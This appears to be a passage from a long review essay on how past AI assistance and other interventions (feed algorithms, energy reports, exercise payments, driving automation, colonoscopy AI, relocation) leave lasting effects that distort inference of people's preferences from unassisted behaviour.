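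People who thought aloud more often later played better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the next move more often later played worse (−0.22). When the assistant was available, however, asking for moves was associated with better results (0.38). People who did better in the assisted game tended to do worse afterwards, so success with the AI was a poor guide to skill without it.

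Another 100 people played Othello without AI. On average, the former AI users finished their unaided games with 0.25 more discs than this group on a 64-square board. The margin of error ran from about 0.6 fewer discs to 1.1 more, so the study found neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. People who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.8 more discs than the group without AI, a significant difference. Even those who had asked for moves most often did not play significantly worse than that group.

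Players who already pay close attention to the board might both think aloud more and learn more, with or without an assistant. Li and colleagues adjusted for three signs of skill from before the AI was available, and the link between thinking aloud and learning remained. But those signs barely predicted unaided play even in the group without AI, so the adjustment is weak. Li and colleagues also rewrote real messages and replayed them, and found that a direct request makes the assistant more likely to give the move. They did not test whether getting people to think aloud would improve their play.

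*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people tested on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. People used the help more when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

### What might reconcile the results

AI use seems to weaken later performance when it replaces a person's own thinking, and to do less harm or even help when the person keeps thinking. This would explain most of the evidence above. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) calls the first kind of use substituting for practice and the second complementing it, and points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but acquire different levels of skill. The paper follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally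 improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for users connected to elite contests. That may be because such contests, which ban AI, select people who have kept practising.

Most of the evidence for this explanation is observational and reflects what people chose to do. Of these studies, only the one by Bastani and colleagues assigned people different kinds of help and compared them.

Differences between the tests probably matter as well. Cruces and colleagues asked about a case that participants had just worked on, whereas the final problems in Liu's experiments were mostly new. A person can remember an answer without being able to solve a new problem. Participants in Argentina could also earn up to about $18 depending on how well they did, while Liu's participants got the same pay whether they tried or not. Good pay might keep people working on a task that has come to feel harder,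 but none of the trials varied the pay to test this.

Much of the harm may also come from missed practice rather than lost skill. In Liu's experiments, the control group was doing fractions while the AI users were copying answers. In the second experiment, the control group did slightly better on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, even though the final ones were harder on the whole. People who had asked for answers did 11 points worse. They had not improved as the control group had, but they had not necessarily become worse at fractions. Ruth knew how to cook before she had an assistant, so her case depends more on whether an established skill fades over months of disuse. Studies of doctors and pilots address that question more directly. Liu, Cruces and Li all tested people soon after a short session with AI, so their results cannot show how long a harm or a gain lasts.

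A gain in skill can also cause errors in inferring preferences from the unassisted week. Suppose Ruth's assistant had explained its recipes so well that the effort of cooking a curry is now 0.2, instead of the 0.5 it would have been had she never used the assistant. She would then cook it 79% of the time rather than 73%, and a system that still assumed an effort of 0.5 would infer that v had risen to 1.8. Cruces and colleagues' result is good news for people who use AI at work, but it gives no more reason than Liu's to treat unassisted choices as a reliable record of preferences.

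Some choices in Ruth's log are easier to misread than others. A change in how planning feels should make little difference to her choice between two frozen meals, since neither takes any planning. Her choice of toast over curry is much easier to misread, because curry takes planning. Her reading may be too, since a long article about housing takes effort that a summary from the assistant would have spared her. If she gives up after two paragraphs, the system may conclude that she has lost interest in housing.

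## Field experiments that switch off feeds, reports and payments

In field experiments, researchers can change a service that people already use and follow its users for weeks or years. The services below include a social media feed, letters about electricity and payments for going to the gym. None of them is an adviser like Ruth's, but the feed resembles hers in that an algorithm chooses what people see.

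In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The default algorithmic feed selected and ordered posts for each user, including some from accounts they did not follow. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

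Before the study, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers ran two experiments at once. Some chronological users switched to the algorithmic feed, some algorithmic users switched to the chronological one, and the rest kept their existing feed for comparison.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, a change that was not statistically significant.

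| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of people's priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
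| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

In each row, the people who stayed on the chronological feed have the lowest figure, and the other three groups are fairly close together. That would make sense if seven weeks with the algorithm were enough to raise people to the level of its regular users, but seven weeks without it were too few to bring regular users back down.

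The effect of switching on differs from the effect of switching off, which does not follow merely from the first being significant and the second not. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 95% margin of error for switching off includes a reversal of at most 0.03 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the estimated effect of switching on.

The algorithm evidently changed some people's views on current news, but neither switch changed which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too fixed to change in a few weeks. The effect on policy views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

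### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to what users did while it was running. The algorithmic feed showed the same people more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% of posts against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts as people who left it on.

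The best evidence for this explanation comes from a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts a person would see on both the chronological and the algorithmic feed, whichever one she was using. Posts by conservative accounts made up about 24% of the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, compared with about 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological one. There had been no such difference before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and probably about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 percentage points.

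A followed account is a stored trace, something that earlier assistance left in a person's surroundings and that still affects her options. It can mislead a system that learns from behaviour. In the choice model described at the start, raising the share of conservative posts in a feed from 15% to 24% multiplies the odds that a reader clicks on one by about 1.8, even if her taste has not changed. A system that treated the chronological feed as free of the algorithm's influence would infer that she had come to like such posts more.

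During Ruth's week without the assistant, her kitchen and phone still hold traces of its influence. The supermarket's app opens on a list of past purchases, most of which the assistant suggested. A recipe site she joined on its advice still emails her every Thursday. She has four bags of lentils in the cupboard. If she set up a standing order when the assistant first suggested saving 80 euros, the money leaves her account without her making a decision that week, but the log records it as a choice.

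Waiting longer would remove only some of these traces. The lentils will run out in a month or two, but the standing order will continue until somebody cancels it.

Stored traces also make it hard to tell where the influence persists. People who left the algorithmic feed may have kept their views because they had come to believe them, or because the accounts they followed kept repeating them. If repetition was the reason, their views might change soon after they unfollowed those accounts. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because everyone stayed on X and kept their list of followed accounts.

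### What the experiment on X left to chance and choice

The researchers randomly assigned the feed that people used during the study, but people had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had been on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. They might respond more to a change of feed.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they reweighted each group to match the other on age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. Second, they used those characteristics to predict which feed each person had started on. If the characteristics explained the difference, people who resembled chronological users should have responded like them whatever feed they had actually used. The researchers found no significant sign of that.

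Both checks depend on the characteristics the survey measured. These were similar in the two groups (average ages were 51.6 and 50.1, for example), so they cannot have predicted the choice of feed very well. Gauthier and colleagues accept that something they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the result. A person who wants control might both turn off an algorithm and react differently when somebody turns it back on.

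Many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one at some point, because Twitter, as X was then called, introduced its algorithm in 2016 and users had to actively choose to avoid it. The chronological group's 37.8% in the first row of the table may therefore already include some of the algorithm's influence, and should not be read as an original preference.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody in the main comparison started with a chronological feed, switched to the algorithmic one, and then switched back. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but that goes further than the experiment did. The people who switched the algorithm off had used it for an unknown time, and their earlier views were not recorded. The comparison therefore can't show whether the algorithm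 had changed their views and the change lasted, or had never changed them.

Lasting influence is still the more likely explanation. Otherwise, regular users of the algorithmic feed must have held, for unrelated reasons, much the same views that seven weeks of the algorithm produced in other people. This coincidence is possible because the two groups chose their feeds and the margins of error are several percentage points wide. Researchers could have learned more by returning half of the users newly switched to the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and surveying them again seven weeks later.

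Nobody knows how long the effect would last. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that it might grow or weaken over a longer period.

### Rereading the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier test, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), switched off only the algorithm. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move consenting users of both platforms from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months.

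Changing the feed made a difference large enough for people to notice. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, reports that people with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, and people with the chronological feed 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the algorithmic group, and they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

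Political attitudes did not change when researchers switched the algorithm off. This could be because the algorithm had never influenced them or because its influence lasted after it was removed, and the null result does not favour either explanation. It counts only against an influence that fades within three months of the algorithm's removal. The experiment on X weakens the inference that the algorithm had little effect on political attitudes.

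An unassisted period would be both necessary and effective only under the third account. If there was no influence, the original attitudes were already visible before the switch, and if the influence lasted, three months were not enough to reveal them.

Facebook also stores traces of its users' past choices. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that a chronological Facebook feed draws on followed pages, groups and friends, which combine well only when an algorithm ranks them. People in the 2020 experiment had built up those connections while an algorithm was helping to decide what they saw. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed therefore did not return them to a time before the algorithm, just as Ruth's unassisted week does not return her to a time before AI assistance.

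This does not prove that Meta's algorithm had changed anyone's politics, because X in 2023 had a different owner and different content, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts. People's feelings about the parties did not change in either study, even when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, so there is no need to assume a hidden lasting influence on those feelings. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers on the Meta project said that a few months in 2020 could not show the algorithms' long-term impact.

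Changing the content that experienced users see can still shift their attitudes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants included a control group with unaltered feeds. The five new ranking methods promoted content such as posts that both parties' supporters would value, or news from credible sources. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

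That change is small, but it weakens the argument that regular users' views are fixed. A chronological feed may leave views unchanged because it still shows users much of what they had already chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues also cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a platform change, so the seven weeks on X may have been too short to show the full effect of switching off the algorithm. Their last survey took place while the extension was still running, so it does not show whether the improvement lasted after it was removed.

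### Two years of letters, then none

A study of household electricity use most closely matches Ruth's case in length of assistance. The company Opower mailed people regular reports comparing their electricity use with that of similar neighbours, with tips for using less. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) studied 234,000 households served by three US utilities. Some never received reports. Among those that did, a randomly chosen third stopped receiving them after about two years, and the others continued.

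In this design, the same households went from getting reports to getting none, and a randomly chosen group had never had any. The experiment on X had neither feature. The carryover is the difference in electricity use between households whose reports had stopped and those that never had any.

| Utility | Saving in the second year of reports | Average saving after the reports stopped | Length of follow-up |
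|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 kWh a day | 0.59 kWh a day | 27 months |
| Northwest | 0.64 kWh a day | 0.58 kWh a day | 30 months |
| Southwest | 0.84 kWh a day | 0.63 kWh a day | 33 months |

These savings are small, only 2 to 3% of a typical household's use, but most of the effect lasted more than two years. Allcott and Rogers estimate that it shrank by 10 to 20% a year. If it kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would disappear in five to ten years.

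The effect of the reports faded much faster at first. Within a couple of weeks of each of the first four reports, households cut their use by about 0.2 kWh a day, but then their use began to rise again. At the rate it rose among households with quarterly reports, each cut would have disappeared in little more than three months. After two years of reports, the effect faded four to eight times more slowly.

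This matters for anyone who follows List's suggestion and uses pilot studies to choose a washout. A pilot on people who had just started receiving reports would have led to a washout of three or four months, far too short for people who had received them for two years. The invented example of one week off in thirteen assumed that influence always fades at the same rate. If long use slows the fading, breaks late in Ruth's two years would be even less informative than that example implied.

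### Habits in the person and purchases in the house

Households could have kept saving electricity because they had learned to turn off the lights or because they had bought a more efficient fridge. Allcott and Rogers looked for purchases in the utilities' records of rebates and loans for efficient appliances, heating, cooling and insulation. In the Southwest, about 48 of every 1,000 households with reports had used one of these schemes, compared with 44 per 1,000 without reports. The difference would account for less than 2% of the electricity saved. At the Northwest utility, such schemes accounted for a similarly small share of the savings in the third year.

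The rest of the savings came from some mixture of habits and smaller purchases that nobody recorded, such as light bulbs bought in an ordinary shop. Savings were larger in winter, and at two of the utilities in summer too, so heating and cooling probably played a part. But meter readings don't show whether someone turned the thermostat down every night or reprogrammed it once and left it.

Brandon and colleagues (2017), in *Do the Effects of Nudges Persist?*, separated the effect of the house from that of its residents by studying 38 Opower experiments after the original residents moved out. The new residents had never received the reports and had no reason to have picked up the old residents' habits. Between 35 and 55% of the saving remained, which suggests that this part came from something left in the building. That inference assumes that homes with and without the reports attracted similar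 new residents. The result is compatible with the tiny share that Allcott and Rogers found in the rebate records if most of the purchases were too small for a rebate.

Somebody else who moved into Ruth's flat might eat more lentils for a while because her lentils and pressure cooker were there, but they would not have her habit of picking up lentils in the shop or her liking for them. Ruth's own log combines the effects of all four.

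A purchase can also change behaviour without changing what anyone wants. A family that buys an efficient fridge uses less electricity even if it cares no more about saving energy than before. An AI system that inferred the family's values from its meter readings would be wrong to conclude that two years of mailed energy reports had made the family care more about saving energy.

### Payments that stop

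Payments for exercise leave fewer physical changes in the home than energy reports do. In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Charness and Gneezy offered students $100 to visit the gym at least eight times in four weeks. In the weeks after the payments ended, the students averaged roughly 1.2 visits a week, up from 0.6 before the study. Attendance in the control group barely changed. The gain came entirely from people who had not been regular visitors, and Allcott and Rogers interpret it as a sign that the payments had helped people form a habit.

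Later tests found weaker lasting effects. Acland and Levy (2015) found a smaller gain after a similar month of payments, and much of it disappeared after the winter holiday. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) paid employees of a large company to use its gym for four weeks and found only small lasting effects. Employees who could also stake their own money on continuing to exercise kept more of the gain, and some of it was still detectable years later. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes of small rewards and reminders on about 61,000 gym members. Nearly half of the programmes raised attendance while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

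In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some people for three weeks to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The researchers regard this as evidence that using social media is a habit, which a few weeks of restraint can weaken. Some of the lasting effect could also have come from changed settings, since a person who turns off notifications to earn the payment may never turn them back on.

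The same study gave some people an app that let them limit their own daily phone use. They used their phones about 22 minutes less a day over 12 weeks. Because the limits remained available throughout, this part of the study shows that people kept using a tool that helped them, but it doesn't show what they would do without it.

### A break that changes people

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterwards, these people held less polarised views on political issues than those who had kept their accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that stored traces may explain why deactivation had a political effect when switching off the algorithm did not, since deactivation also removes posts from the accounts a user follows. They also cite a later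 study from the 2020 election, in which deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation also freed about an hour a day, and what people did with that time may have affected their politics.

Several weeks after the 2018 break ended, people who had taken it reported using the Facebook app 22% less than those who had not. Stored traces cannot easily explain this, because their friends and groups were still there when they came back and should have drawn them into using Facebook as much as before. More likely, four weeks away had weakened a habit, or people had learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected.

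That should worry anyone who plans to use breaks to measure preferences. A week without the assistant is much shorter than four weeks without Facebook, and its effect may be smaller. But if a break changes how Ruth feels about cooking or about taking advice, her choices during the next break will partly reflect that change, as will her choices in the assisted weeks in between.

The interventions that researchers did withdraw varied greatly in how much they left behind.

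| Intervention | Length | Effect while it lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy reports | About two years | 0.64 to 0.85 kWh a day less electricity | 0.58 to 0.63 kWh a day less, on average, over 27 to 33 months |
| Payment for gym visits (Charness and Gneezy) | Four weeks | At least eight visits needed for the $100 | About 1.2 visits a week instead of 0.6, over the following weeks |
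| Payment for less phone use | Three weeks | 56 minutes a day less | 19 minutes less for three weeks, then 12 minutes less for three weeks |
| Payment to deactivate Facebook | Four weeks | No Facebook | 22% less use of the app several weeks later |

The energy reports continued for far longer than the payments, which may be enough to explain why their effect lasted longer too. Effort may be another reason, since an efficient fridge keeps saving electricity and a followed account keeps supplying posts without further action, while a gym habit requires repeated trips. The studies differ in too many other ways to test the effort explanation properly. If it is right, the assistant's influence on Ruth's savings could last for years through a standing order she has stopped noticing, while its more laborious recipes could disappear from her log within weeks, however much she likes them.

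## Drivers, pilots, doctors and consumers after long exposure

Some people already alternate between working with assistance and working alone. A driver takes the wheel back when the automated part of a journey ends, and a doctor may have a detection system one day but not the next. Most of the people in this section had years of practice before the assistance began, as Ruth had with cooking, so they are a better guide to her than someone who learns to diagnose a made-up disease in ten minutes.

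### Following too closely after automated driving

Automated cars can save fuel by travelling in a convoy with very little space between them. Brandenburg and Skottke (2014), in *Switching from manual to automated driving and reverse*, analysed an experiment on how people drive after leaving such a convoy. In a simulator, 19 people drove manually behind another car for 12 km, let the automation drive for 33 km (about 20 minutes), then drove the last 12 km manually. The automation stayed 0.3 seconds behind the car ahead, about 8 metres at 100 km/h. Drivers chose their own distance in the manual stretches.

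The drivers' average gap to the car ahead was 2.7 seconds (75 metres) before the automation and 2.1 seconds (58 metres) after it. Some drivers came within half a second of the car ahead.

The gap drivers leave is partly a choice about risk, so a system that learned their preferences from the last stretch would model them as more willing to take risks than before. But the change could also have come from how they judged distance or danger. After 20 minutes at 8 metres, 58 metres may look longer than it used to, or drivers may have decided that short gaps were safer than they had thought because nothing bad happened at 8 metres. In either case, they could care about safety as much as before.

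A comparison group of 22 people drove the whole 60 km manually. Their gaps slowly grew, so a long drive alone does not explain why the other drivers' gaps shrank. Drivers in both groups came to wander more within their lane, so the wandering after automation is not evidence of lost skill. The comparison group was an imperfect control, because the researchers added it later at a different university and its members were on average five years younger.

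About 10 km after drivers took over again, or six minutes at that speed, their shorter gaps had returned to what they were just before the automation. This doesn't show that the effect had worn off completely, because the comparison group's gaps kept growing throughout the journey. The drivers' earlier behaviour is not quite the same as their original preference, since without the automation they would probably have been further back by then.

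Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, analysed 28 people driving on simulated city roads. Each person experienced automation that kept a gap of 0.5 seconds to the car ahead and automation that kept a gap of 1.5 seconds. In manual driving, the average gap fell from 3.78 seconds before any automation to 2.7 seconds afterwards. It fell by 1.25 seconds after the short automated gap and by 0.9 seconds after the long one.

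This study had no group that drove manually throughout, and the baseline was always measured first, so some of the one-second fall could come from getting used to the simulator. That objection doesn't apply to the 0.35-second difference between the two settings, because every driver experienced both and the order varied. This difference was only just statistically significant, but it is the result most clearly due to the automation.

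Most drivers disliked the short setting, and 84% disagreed that it kept a safe distance, but drivers still followed more closely after using it. Those who did a task on a screen during the automated stretch changed as much as those who were free to watch the road. Drivers also judged the effect poorly. After the long setting, those who said the automation had changed their driving tended to have changed less. After the short setting, there was no relation between what drivers said and how much they had changed.

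An assistant might change what Ruth does even where she disagrees with it. If its grocery plans always cost more than she thought they should, her idea of a normal bill could still gradually rise, perhaps without her noticing.

In the driving study, gaps shrank by 1.23 seconds when the same car stayed in front after the driver took over, but by 0.92 seconds when that car had turned off beforehand and the driver then met a new one. This break seems to have weakened the carryover, but only by about a quarter.

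### What pilots keep and what they forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it.

The first test measured how well the pilots flew by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the automatic controls and the on-screen steering guidance turned off, but the group still did reasonably well. During the descent towards the airport, they went off course on one of 48 assignments, missed the assigned speed on seven and missed the assigned altitude on five. With the autopilot on, they never went off course, missed the speed four times and missed the altitude once. Casner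 and colleagues describe the difference as a degree of rustiness.

Then the pilots had to navigate without the computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. They had all learned to do this early in their careers but no longer practised it.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
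| Find the point at which to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without a mistake. The others still knew how to work the equipment, and nearly all of them could tune the beacon and fly to it. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

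The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. When the researchers made the altimeter lag and disabled the automatic warnings, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep the skill by following what the computer is doing and lose it when they stop. That would match the evidence from students and puzzle players who kept thinking while an AI helped them. But pilots who daydream a lot might navigate badly even if a computer had never done it for them.

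The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no scores from before its own pilots had used it. Perhaps navigating by beacon is harder than holding a speed, and these pilots would have made some of the same mistakes 20 years earlier. An older experiment makes forgetting a more likely explanation. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures had declined significantly.

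For Ruth, the equivalents might be chopping an onion and planning five dinners around one shopping trip. If cooking is like flying, she can still make a curry once she has the ingredients, but she has trouble deciding what to buy. Her log would then contain fewer dishes that need planning, and a system could again mistake this for a change in taste.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known figures on doctors come from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. One common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

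Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the records of four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

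| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate in both periods, so any growths they had begun to miss were probably less serious.

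The bottom two rows show how carryover can distort an evaluation. Detection on days with AI was three points higher than on days without it after its arrival, but three points lower than in the months before. Neither difference is statistically significant. In the tissue experiments, carryover made the AI's effect look smaller than it was. Here it might make the AI look more helpful than it was, if doctors working without it had become worse than they used to be. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have inflated the benefits reported in earlier trials.

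All of this assumes that AI caused the fall, but the study compares two periods and includes no clinic that went without AI in both. Much else changed between the periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

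The patients may have differed too. In the later period they were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. Adjusting for age, sex and alarming symptoms hardly changed the result. But this accounts only for recorded differences, and for more than a third of the patients the records do not give the reason for the examination.

In randomised trials, this kind of software raised detection by about eight points on average. If the patients, the workload and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, detection on days with AI should therefore have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill, if a less watchful doctor also finds less with the software's help. The figures fit either explanation.

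Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) take a related view in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on software to mark growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on getting the whole bowel into view. That is sensible while the software is on but unsafe when it is off, and they recommend regular practice without it.

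A changed habit should be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but the doctors in this study did 47% of the examinations without the software after it was introduced. If AI did cause the fall, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

In their reply to the journal's correspondents, Budzyń and two of his coauthors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for proper trials. There is also contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls its results a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with this kind of software. For now, the Polish figures justify a randomised trial on experienced doctors, like those already run on students, but they are weak evidence of how much skill such doctors lose.

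### Clinicians who picked up a model's rule

Finding an adenoma takes skill, but deciding whether a patient needs another test also involves weighing the test's benefits against its drawbacks. *When the Model Trains You* (Kwong and colleagues, 2024) describes a change in this kind of decision among clinicians treating children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The team had developed a model to predict from ultrasound images which children had a blockage. They tested it "silently", meaning that its predictions were not supposed to influence treatment.

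After the silent trial, the share of children sent on for a scan with a radioactive tracer had dropped from 80% to 58%. Kwong and colleagues found no change in staff, guidelines or patients that would account for the drop. Their explanation, as Vicente and Matute summarise it, is that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the criteria behind the model's predictions and adopted them.

If that is right, people can adopt an AI's way of deciding without receiving any advice. A system that listed everything it had suggested to Ruth and tried to correct for those suggestions would miss this influence. Suppose that after two years of weekly plans she has absorbed a pattern of beans twice a week, fish on Friday and meat only at weekends. She could apply it to dishes the assistant never mentioned, much as participants in the tissue experiments applied the AI's rule to samples it had never advised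 on.

The evidence is one case study without a comparison group. Clinicians elsewhere may have been ordering fewer of these scans in the same years, and people who work on a model also spend a lot of time thinking about the disease. The change may also have been good, since a child who doesn't need a scan is better off without it.

### Brands that people take with them

None of these studies followed people long enough to show what happens to tastes over decades. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied this in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* by looking at Americans who had moved from one state to another. The leading brand of coffee or mayonnaise often differs between regions. The researchers combined the shopping records of about 38,000 households, covering 238 kinds of packaged goods, with a survey of where people had lived, so they could compare the brands migrants bought with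 those bought by lifelong residents of their old and new states.

About 60% of the gap between the two states closed as soon as people moved. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and migrants still differed detectably from their neighbours 50 years after moving.

If a brand of coffee has 70% of the market in one state and 30% in another, someone who moves from the first to the second would go from buying it 70% of the time to about 46% almost at once. Twenty years later she would still buy it about 38% of the time, compared with 30% for the people around her.

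These two stages correspond to the two parts of the choice formula at the start, the options on offer and the person's taste for them. Prices, shelf space and advertising change on the day of the move, and purchases respond. The tastes people bring with them change much more slowly. Ruth's week without the assistant is like a move because the source of her options changes overnight, but she keeps the same kitchen, shops and saved shopping list.

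An unassisted week may be a poor test of original preferences. If an assistant's influence faded as slowly as a home state's, two years without the assistant would remove less than 7% of what remained after the first day.

The same figure is also reassuring, because it shows how slowly a new influence takes hold as well as how slowly an old one fades. In their first two years, migrants close less than 7% of the remaining gap between their tastes and those of their new neighbours. If two years with an assistant are like two years in a new state, Ruth's liking for her usual coffee has barely changed, and most of the assistant's effect on her coffee purchases would disappear as soon as it stopped choosing for her. Such slow change would be a problem mainly for people who had used an assistant for decades, or since childhood.

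That comparison may be too generous. Moving to a new state changes the brands on the shelf, whereas an assistant can recommend foods that suit Ruth's tastes. It can also introduce her to foods she had no opinion about, like the lentil curry, where there is no old taste to overcome.

It is hard to tell whether the migrants kept buying their old brands because they liked the taste, out of habit, or because they hadn't tried the alternatives. The shopping records covered only a couple of years, so the estimate of how slowly their purchases changed relies mainly on comparing people who moved at different times. Someone who moved in 1960 may differ in other ways from someone who moved in 2000. People also choose where to live, though probably not because of the brands sold there.

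Inertia seems unlikely to fully explain why old tastes persist, because people sometimes pay to satisfy them. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories for the money they spent on food than their neighbours did, even in households short of calories. He attributes this to a strong preference for the foods of their home state.

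### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

People usually choose their next spoken word with little deliberation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, including "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", in recordings of speech from before and after its release in November 2022. A later version of the paper covers about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. The use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

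Some academics may have read out talks that ChatGPT had helped them write. Those recordings would show assisted writing rather than a lasting change in how people speak. Podcast conversations are less open to this objection. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used only unscripted conversations from science and technology podcasts, totalling 22.1 million words. They found a moderate but significant rise in words associated with AI and no consistent change in those words' synonyms. A shift in topics would probably have affected both. They leave open whether AI caused the rise or whether it is ordinary language change.

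Neither study identified which speakers had used ChatGPT, and nobody in either study stopped using it. The recordings therefore can't show how long people keep its vocabulary after they give it up, or whether the speakers got the words from ChatGPT directly, since someone who has never used it can pick up "delve" from a colleague.

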